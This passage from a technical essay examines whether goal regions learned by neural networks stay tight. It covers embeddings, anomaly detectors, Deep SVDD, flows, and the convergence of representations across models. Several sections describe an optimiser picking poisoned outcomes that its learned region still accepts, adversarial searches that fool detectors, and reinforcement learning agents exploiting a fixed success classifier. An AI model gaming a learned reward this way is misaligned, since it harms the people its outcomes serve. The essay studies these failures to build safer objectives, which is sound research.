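| Full ellipsoid | ±25.0 | ±12.5 | ±0.25 |
| Two components | ±21.5 | ±10.7 | no limit |
| Two components and a limit on reconstruction error | ±24.4 | ±12.2 | ±0.19 |
| The same, if the compression also drops a harmless feature with variance 1 | ±24.4 | ±12.2 | ±1.95 |

With one lost direction, the remedy keeps the accepted region only 11% larger than the smallest possible. It does worse in the last row because the error limit has to allow for ordinary variation in the harmless feature, and an optimiser can use all of that allowance for toxin. In a photograph, the harmless variation might be the exact position of every grain of rice, so the allowance could be large.

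Weighting each lost direction by how much it normally varies would fix this. But that requires estimating the variation in every direction, including those the embedding was supposed to remove, so the dimension problem returns.

Another weakness of nonlinear autoencoders is that they may accept the weird objects that worried Taylor and colleagues. Every accepted outcome has to be close to something that the decoder, the half that rebuilds examples, can produce from a point in R, which limits the volume. But R also contains points between the examples, and nobody has checked whether the decoder produces weird objects there.

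### Preserving distances

Another remedy is to stop the embedding from moving distant outcomes close together. A map is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of outcomes,

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖.

The left-hand inequality implies that if an outcome's features are within ρ of an approved example's features, the outcome itself is within ρ/L₁ of that example. A bounded region in feature space therefore has a bounded preimage.

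Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map to fewer dimensions has this property. They also described how to find a counterexample when φ is smooth. If φ turns n numbers into m, then at any point there are at least n − m directions in which a small step of length ε changes the features by only about ε². A thousand steps of length 0.001 can therefore cover a distance of 1 while changing the features by about 0.001 in total, and shorter steps make the total change as small as one likes. An optimiser could use the same procedure to move away from the approved examples while staying inside R.

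*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) notes that a network can roughly preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. This is compatible with the argument above if the distances are between a limited set of points. For instance, a random projection to a few hundred dimensions can preserve the distances among a million photographs fairly well. But an optimiser chooses its outcome after the projection is fixed, so it can pick one that differs from a photograph only in a direction that the projection discards.

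Designers often build these networks from blocks of the form x + g(x), where g multiplies distances by at most c. If c is below 1, each block is bi-Lipschitz with L₁ = 1 − c. These constants multiply across blocks, so the guarantee weakens quickly. With c = 0.9, ten blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. Smith and colleagues point out that people often allow c to exceed 1, which removes the guarantee, and that most image networks also reduce the dimension by discarding pixels between blocks.

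Such networks still detect unusual images well in practice. Smith and colleagues argue that this is because, under certain conditions, the networks preserve differences in an image's broad pattern, though differences that alternate from pixel to pixel can vanish. Their theory would therefore give some assurance against a burrito of the wrong shape, but not against one with a fine powder on it.

A bi-Lipschitz map needs at least as many features as the input has numbers, so it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. It also has to respect the original distances, although one reason to learn an embedding was to replace them with better ones. As *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) observes, someone has to choose which distance to preserve, and this is hard for high-dimensional data.

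### Learning features from wider data

A network can't learn about toxins from approved burritos, but it might from other data. Suppose a wider collection of dishes includes 1% with 100 milligrams of toxin. The toxin readings then have a variance of about 99, so a compression based on this collection would probably keep them. The AI can then draw its region around the approved burritos in the compressed features. Since the approved burritos' toxin readings are all close to zero, the region again limits toxin tightly.

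Rippel and colleagues explain their results by arguing that combinations of features that never vary among good products are hard to learn from good products alone, but a network can learn them from a large collection of other images. This seems to me the most promising of the remedies, because the wider data only have to vary in the right directions, and nobody has to label them or say which outcomes are bad.

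A toxin that appears nowhere in the wider collection is as hard to detect as before, so part of Yudkowsky's objection to negative examples still applies. Rippel and colleagues expected their method to do worse on images unlike everyday photographs, such as medical scans.

Keeping the directions with little variance leaves many features, which again increases the amount of data needed. Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should have rejected 0.3% of good products if their fitted distribution had been right. It rejected 13.5% with the features of a small network and 44.7% with those of a larger one, even after they added altered copies of the images to the training set. Calibrating the threshold on fresh examples would correct the rejection rate, but only by making the region larger.

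### Requiring several embeddings to agree

An AI could also use several embeddings and accept an outcome only if it falls inside the region for each one. The accepted set is then the intersection of the preimages, which is never larger than any one of them. To guarantee that the intersection holds 90% of approvals, each region has to hold more than 90%, and with five embeddings, 98% each is enough.

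But several embeddings side by side are one longer embedding, so Smith and colleagues' argument applies to them too. Suppose 10,000 numbers describe an outcome and each embedding has 100 features. With ten embeddings, there are still at least 9,000 independent directions at every point in which an optimiser can move without changing any feature. Removing all such directions takes at least 100 embeddings, which together have at least as many features as there were original numbers.

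In practice, a few embeddings might be enough to cover the directions that matter, provided they miss different ones. Ten autoencoders trained on the same approved burritos would probably all fail to encode the toxin.

### Concepts that different minds share

These remedies are all meant to keep directions that an embedding might lose. A more hopeful possibility is that a capable learner will keep the right ones anyway, because the world favours certain concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept must also be present in another's model.

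Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to determine it.

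Temperature is their standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, you can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk. Once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give you almost no information about those of a distant one.

The theorem states that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal her latent, it is something they have in common. Bob's latent captures everything they have in common, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

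The filling of a burrito is probably close to a natural latent. It can be identified from either half, and it explains much of what the halves have in common. A toxin mixed evenly through the burrito might also qualify, but a toxin in a single bite would not, because one half would contain no trace of it. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires that some quantity can be computed from either part and that the parts are independent given that quantity.

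In most real cases the conditions hold only approximately, so the theorem allows a small error, measured in bits of average uncertainty. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and asks whether most flips were heads. Knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of average uncertainty about the answer.

An average of this kind is a poor safeguard against rare dangers. If one burrito in a billion is poisoned, the uncertainty about whether a given burrito is poisoned is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits. Bob could leave poison out of his model, and Alice's concept would still be a function of his model to within that error. An optimiser that uses Bob's model could then pick a poisoned burrito every time.

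Even an exact match would not settle which region is smallest. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, but they may use different scales, and Le Lan and Dinh showed that changing the scale can change which points have higher density.

### Whether models converge

Wentworth and Lorell see signs of shared concepts in existing AI. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes approach a common representation of reality as they improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no agreement on what the models are converging to.

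Much of the evidence comes from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, a vision model is used to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten most similar captions, and the overlap is the share of pairs that appear in both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with many more pictures to choose from, and the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pictures to 0.8% with 15 million. With few pictures, both models may match a car with the only other car, but with millions, the vision model may find a car in the same pose and the language model a car of the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their matches in the larger collections.

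Koepke and colleagues also compared the models direction by direction and found that vision and language models agreed best on the three strongest directions in each, with a correlation of 0.75 between their distances. Adding all the weaker directions lowered the correlation to 0.55. Each model used the weaker directions consistently, so they were not noise. This is a problem for a conservative concept because the limits on unusual ingredients tend to be in the weak directions, where the models agree less.

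Some of the apparent similarity between models may be an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models look more alike even when they have nothing in common, partly because there are more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all distances at once, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close together, but not in how far apart they are.

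Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They found that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, and that the trend in overall similarity kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They leave open whether whole representations converge. They also think scale explains at least part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found, because ten neighbours among millions are much closer than ten among a thousand. That is a fair objection to using the drop as evidence against any convergence, but a goal concept may well need agreement at the finer scale.

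Two learners could agree on which examples are neighbours and still learn different goals. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations, such as which examples are neighbours, from geometry, which includes the distances between them. Volume belongs to geometry. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, two learners with different training objectives can agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. Such learners could draw different smallest regions around the same approved examples.

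Models may also be alike for reasons unrelated to the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had a similarity of 0.864 before training and 0.612 afterwards, which suggests that part of the resemblance comes from their common design. If so, requiring several models to agree protects people less than it would if the models were independent, because models that share a design may make the same mistakes.

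## Experiments with regions drawn by neural networks

Most tests of how tight a learned region is use photographs. Researchers give a network pictures of approved kinds, draw a region around their features, and check how many pictures of other kinds fall inside. They usually report either the false acceptance rate or the AUROC. The false acceptance rate is the share of unwanted pictures that fall inside a region holding 95% of new approved ones, which corresponds to α = 0.95. The AUROC, which doesn't require choosing α, is the chance that a random unwanted picture is scored as more unusual than a random approved one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

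Researchers usually take the unwanted pictures from existing collections, without selecting for ones that a particular detector accepts. An AI with a learned goal, however, would search for outcomes inside its own region. Detectors that are almost perfect on unusual pictures from existing collections can do worse than guessing when a program searches for pictures that fool them.

### Ordinary unusual pictures

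The best current embeddings come from foundation models, large networks trained on huge general collections of images. In *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), nearly all the foundation models reached an AUROC above 98% at spotting defective factory products. Models that were better at classifying everyday images also tended to be better at spotting defects.

One defect-free picture of each product can be enough to detect defects. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025), a detector given one example per product had an AUROC of 96.1% with features from DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and 79.0% with features from CLIP, which learned to match pictures to captions. CLIP may do worse because captions seldom mention small scratches. Scott and Nowak's bounds would not justify a region drawn from one example. The detector works because the foundation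 model has already learned from other pictures which differences matter.

Unfamiliar objects are much harder to detect than defects. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test from mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of objects. They checked 2,597 pictures that an earlier review had failed to assign to any class, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside all 1,000. One shows a Denison barb, a fish originally labeled as an electric ray. The table shows how many unwanted pictures EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study, accepted with the best of 21 detection methods.

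| Unwanted pictures | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, an earlier set checked by hand | 16.9% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier set | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The same network can therefore seem to have a very tight region or a very loose one, depending on the test. A much larger model, DINOv3-7B, still accepted 64.4% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures. These rates make the networks look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the best method for each set after seeing the results. But people had already mistaken these 655 objects for members of the 1,000 classes, so they are harder to reject than a random unfamiliar object.

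Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that can compare a picture with words. The detector accepts a picture if it matches the names of the 1,000 classes better than a list of other names. Without such a list, the model SigLIP2-g accepted 71.8% of the unwanted pictures. The rate fell to 51.3% when a language model listed about 20 similar things for each class, and to 6.0% when the list contained the correct names of the unwanted objects.

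This suggests that the embedding had kept most of the information needed to reject these pictures, and that the difficulty was knowing where to put the boundary. It also slightly weakens Yudkowsky's objection to negative examples, since a person no longer has to think of each one. But half of the unwanted objects still fell inside the boundary, even with nearly 20,000 suggestions.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

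Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better detection methods alone will not solve this. Many detectors use the features of a classifier that learned only to sort approved pictures into classes. Such a detector tests whether a picture's features are unusual, not whether the picture came from a different distribution. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the AUROC for detecting dogs was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them nearly the same features.

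Even if the features contain the difference, the detector may not pick out the ones that show it. Li and colleagues measured how far a picture's features lay from those of the training classes, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unwanted pictures to find those directions, and the best directions for one set could make detection worse on another.

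Larger models reduce the problem slowly. For the largest version of DINOv2, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both approved and unwanted features, and its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That seems too strong, because their classifier was linear and a curved boundary might do better.

Adding a class for "anything else" helps only with things that resemble its examples. In one experiment, the approved classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "anything else" examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network then classified bottles and cans as unwanted, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

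In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this inflates published results. Researchers often fit a detector to some pictures from an unwanted collection and test it on other pictures from the same collection. Lee and Kang repeated the test with a collection that was not used to fit the detector. The table gives average AUROCs for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six designs trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

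| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting to unwanted pictures | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit, tested on the same collection | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Linear fit, tested on a new collection | 91.7% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, fitting the detector to unwanted pictures made it worse at recognising new kinds, because it had mostly learned what one collection looked like. Using unwanted pictures to choose a single constant didn't cause this harm, so a few real rejections may still help set a threshold.

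Li and colleagues extend their argument to density. Whether an outcome is more likely to be unwanted depends on the ratio p(x | unwanted)/p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine this ratio. In their example, approved outcomes follow N(0,1) and unwanted ones follow N(2,1). For α = 0.95, the true density gives a region from −1.96 to 1.96, which accepts 48% of the unwanted outcomes. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, would accept everything below 1.64, which includes only 36% of the unwanted outcomes.

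So a worse model of the approved data can make a better detector. This is a good reason not to judge detectors by how well they model that data, but it is less of an objection to using a conservative concept. The second region does better only because the unwanted outcomes happen to lie on the right. It also includes every value to the left, however extreme, and an optimiser could select one of those values. When nobody knows where the unwanted outcomes lie, the first region is still the sensible choice.

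### Packing the examples into a sphere

All of these detectors draw regions in features that a network learned for some other purpose. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trained a network specifically to make the region small. Their method, Deep SVDD, adapts an older one that finds the smallest ball around most of the examples in a fixed feature space. It chooses the network φ and a radius R to minimise

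R² + (1/(νn)) · Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the ball small, and the second charges for examples outside it. The centre c is fixed, and ν is an upper limit on the share of examples that may lie outside, so it plays the role of 1 − α. If people trust all the examples, a simpler version drops R and minimises the average squared distance from c.

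This objective has a weakness because it measures the ball in feature space, and the network controls where outcomes land in that space. The network can map every outcome to c. The ball then has a radius of zero, but the region accepts every outcome. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three conditions that make it possible.

- If training can move c, the network can set all its weights to zero and put c wherever its constant output lands. One should therefore fix c in advance, away from that point. Ruff and colleagues used the average output before training.
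- A bias term is a constant that a layer adds whatever the input. Biases alone can produce c, so the network should have none.
- Some activation functions, which transform the output of each unit, level off at a nonzero value. A unit can then give practically the same output for every example, which has the same effect as a bias. Functions without such a limit avoid this.

These rules do not prevent every kind of collapse. Suppose each approved burrito has exactly one tortilla. A network without biases can multiply the number of tortillas by c and ignore everything else. It then maps every approved burrito to c, along with any poisoned burrito that has one tortilla.

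Ruff and colleagues tested the simpler version of Deep SVDD by treating one class of pictures as approved and the other nine as unwanted. On handwritten digits, its average AUROC was 94.8%, compared with 91.3% for the older method without a neural network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, both methods averaged 64.8%, and a kernel density estimate averaged 64.9%. Deep SVDD scored 50.8% on birds, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Learning features from 5,000 approved photographs alone gave no advantage over the simple methods. This is consistent with the success of foundation models, which learn from much wider data.

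Later work tries to fix the method. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adds a penalty when the features in a batch of examples vary too little, or trains the network with injected noise. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that the learned sphere can contain a large empty space, because nothing makes the examples fill it. An optimiser could use that space. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a problem with the original method, along with its roughly estimated centre and radius.

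*Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 97.7% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10. That is far above Ruff and colleagues' 64.8%, but the newer method also learns from labelled anomalies. Lee and Kang's finding is a reason to test it on anomalies from a different source.

### Charging the network for shrinking space

Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, offer a repair that deals with the cause of collapse. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns complicated data into a simple distribution, such as a normal one. They use flows that change volume by the same factor everywhere, and prove that training one to give the examples a high likelihood amounts to minimising

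average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² − ln |det J|,

where |det J| is the factor by which φ multiplies volumes. The first term is the simple version of Deep SVDD. The second makes it costly to shrink the space, and the cost of a complete collapse is infinite.

Suppose that, in the toxin example from the previous section, φ can only rescale each feature. For a feature with variance v and scale s, the objective is s²v − ln s, which is lowest when s² = 1/(2v). The grams of rice, grams of cheese and toxin readings had variances of 100, 25 and 0.01, so their scales are about 0.07, 0.14 and 7.1. This objective therefore magnifies the toxin reading, which compression by variance dropped. A typical burrito ends up about 1.2 from the centre, and one with 50 milligrams of toxin about 354 away.

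If the toxin reading never varied, the best scale would be infinite. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which training inflates the volume factor without limit, and they control it with a prior assumption about the factor's size. Their flows keep as many dimensions as they receive, so they do not reduce the data needed to learn a region. In tests on factory products, replacing the usual flows with theirs gave consistent improvements. But the detectors they modified apply flows to the features of another network, and a flow cannot restore a toxin reading that the other network has discarded.

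### When a model prefers the wrong pictures

A flow also gives a density for every input, so one could use it to estimate a minimum volume set directly. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. Their Glow flow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, as in the tests by Serrà and colleagues.

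Their analysis showed that the effect would persist in any version of Glow that changes volume equally everywhere, whatever its parameters. Abu Zaid and colleagues' flows have the same property, so preventing collapse alone probably won't prevent this failure on raw pixels.

A simple case shows how a well-fitted density can have this effect. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 independent numbers that follow N(0,1) in approved pictures and have the same mean but half the standard deviation in unwanted ones. The unwanted pictures lie closer to the centre, so their log-density under the approved distribution is higher by about 1,150 on average. Almost every unwanted picture would have a higher density than almost every approved one.

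Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the models they tested were capturing low-level statistics instead of what the pictures showed. Serrà and colleagues later pointed to the simplicity of the pictures, Zhang and colleagues to estimation error, and Le Lan and Dinh to the choice of coordinates.

The problem persists. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced it with Glow, trained either on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of celebrities. The effect was strongest when the training pictures were more complex than the unwanted ones. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, allow likelihood to be calculated exactly, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that this likelihood has the same limitation. Li and colleagues found that flows with a better likelihood on faces were not consistently better at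 detecting other pictures. In August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still described the effect as limiting how reliable likelihood is.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that likelihood is the best possible detector if the unwanted data are spread uniformly. This is the Neyman–Pearson result again, with ordinary volume as μ. Images of house numbers are very far from uniform noise, so the result does not cover them. Järve and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on a network's features instead of pixels, to test whether using pixels caused the detection failures.

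One recent repair seems to depend little on the density. Kim and Yoon keep a memory bank of approved pictures and disturb each new picture more the less it resembles these. The flow then gives approved pictures a higher likelihood than others. But this also works if the flow receives only noise in place of the original picture, so most of the useful information presumably comes from the comparison with the memory bank.

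The failure may matter less for outcomes described by a table of measurements. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the failure is rare in such data. A density over a burrito's weight and salt content could therefore be more trustworthy than one over the pixels of its image, if someone has measured the right properties.

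### Pictures found by a search

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) tested the same kind of detector on ordinary pictures and on pictures that a search had altered. The detector divides a product photograph into small patches and computes DINOv2 features for each. It then measures each patch's distance from the nearest patch in four good example pictures, and averages the largest distances.

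The nearest example can change abruptly as a picture changes, so it is hard to search by following the slope of the score. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and followed its slope for 20 steps. The search could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. It made defective products look more normal to the detector and good products look more defective.

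They also built a defence that scores several slightly shifted copies of a picture, takes the median, and uses another small network to undo the attack's effect on the features. The last column of the table shows results for a search that takes this defence into account. All figures are AUROCs.

| Set of products | Ordinary pictures | After the search | With the defence | Search adapted to the defence |
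|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 91.2% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 78.7% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

An AUROC of 25.8% means the detector usually rated good products as more suspicious than defective ones. The defence helped a lot, but on two of the three sets the detector was still not much better than guessing.

The experiment shows that a network can score almost perfectly on ordinary defects and still fail under a fairly mild search, but the numbers don't directly measure how a learned goal would fail. Half of the attack makes good products look bad, which an optimiser has no reason to do, so that half exaggerates the danger. On the other hand, the search had to stay very close to a real photograph, whereas an AI could build an entirely new object.

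An earlier test shows why it matters which system an attack targets. Ruff and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on 780 pictures of stop signs, then tested it on 270 normal signs and 20 that an attack program had altered, and it achieved an AUROC of 80.3%. They tested all the competing detectors on the same altered signs, so the attack was not tailored to Deep SVDD. Khan and Krawczyk's attack used the detector's own features and examples and had a much larger effect.

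Small changes to a picture can move its features a long way. A more worrying problem for a conservative concept is that large changes can leave the features the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed with handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs that one can change the content that determines almost any picture's class without changing the network's hidden activations. Every region in feature space then accepts both versions of the picture or neither.

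They blame this partly on cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. A network can do well on it with just enough information to pick the right class, so training does little to preserve the rest. Defending against small changes can make the problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to ignore such changes were more vulnerable to changes that alter what a picture shows. A detector that learns to ignore all differences below a certain size will also ignore a small difference that matters, such as a pinch of ricin.

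### Agents that learn from examples of success

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward, provides the closest test of a goal learned from examples. People can supply pictures or other records of successful outcomes instead of defining the reward themselves. The obvious method is to train a classifier to distinguish these examples from the results of random behaviour, then reward the agent for outcomes that the classifier labels as successes.

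Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warn in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that the agent can learn to exploit such a classifier. Random behaviour produces only a small share of the possible outcomes, so the classifier has no data on many outcomes that a trained agent can reach. If it wrongly classifies one of these as a success, the agent is rewarded for producing it.

Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier as the agent learns:

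1. Let the agent act and record the results.
2. Train the classifier to tell the success examples from these results, all of which count as negatives.
3. Train the agent to do better by the new classifier, and repeat.

An outcome that the classifier mistakes for success gets a lower score once the agent has produced it often. Suppose the classifier's model gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% among successes, and random behaviour produces it once in a million attempts. A classifier that compares the two rates would be 99.9% confident of success. If the agent then produces the outcome in half of its attempts, and all its attempts become negative examples, the confidence falls to 0.2%.

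Fu and colleagues give the classifier the form D = p/(p + π), where p comes from the learned model of success and π is the agent's probability. The reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to log p − log π, the logarithm of a density ratio, so the agent loses reward for concentrating on outcomes that are rare among the successes. In effect, training reduces a KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and the model of success.

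The experiments compared VICE with a fixed classifier. In one task the agent moved through a maze, in another a simulated four-legged robot called the ant crawled to a target, and in the third a robot arm pushed an object into place. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | Reward for true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
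| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started three metres from its target and made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. In a variant where it had to succeed only once per attempt, it ended up 3.93 metres away on average, farther than it began. These averages do not show how often the agent found a trick and how often it failed to learn. VICE even did better than a reward for true success in the ant and pusher tasks, probably because its classifier also gives some credit for getting closer.

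VICE uses outcomes the agent produces as negative examples, so people don't have to imagine them, which Yudkowsky thought they could not do reliably. This is harmless in a simulated maze, but an AI that cooks would have to serve bad burritos before VICE could use them as negative examples.

Another limitation is that VICE, though effective against exploitation, needs thousands of examples of success at the start, as Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* explains. The method in a follow-up paper, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), starts with fewer. The robot shows a person some of the states it reaches and asks whether they count as success. Real robots learned their tasks this way in one to four hours. The person's answers can correct a classifier that misreads a picture, but they can't supply information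 missing from the picture.
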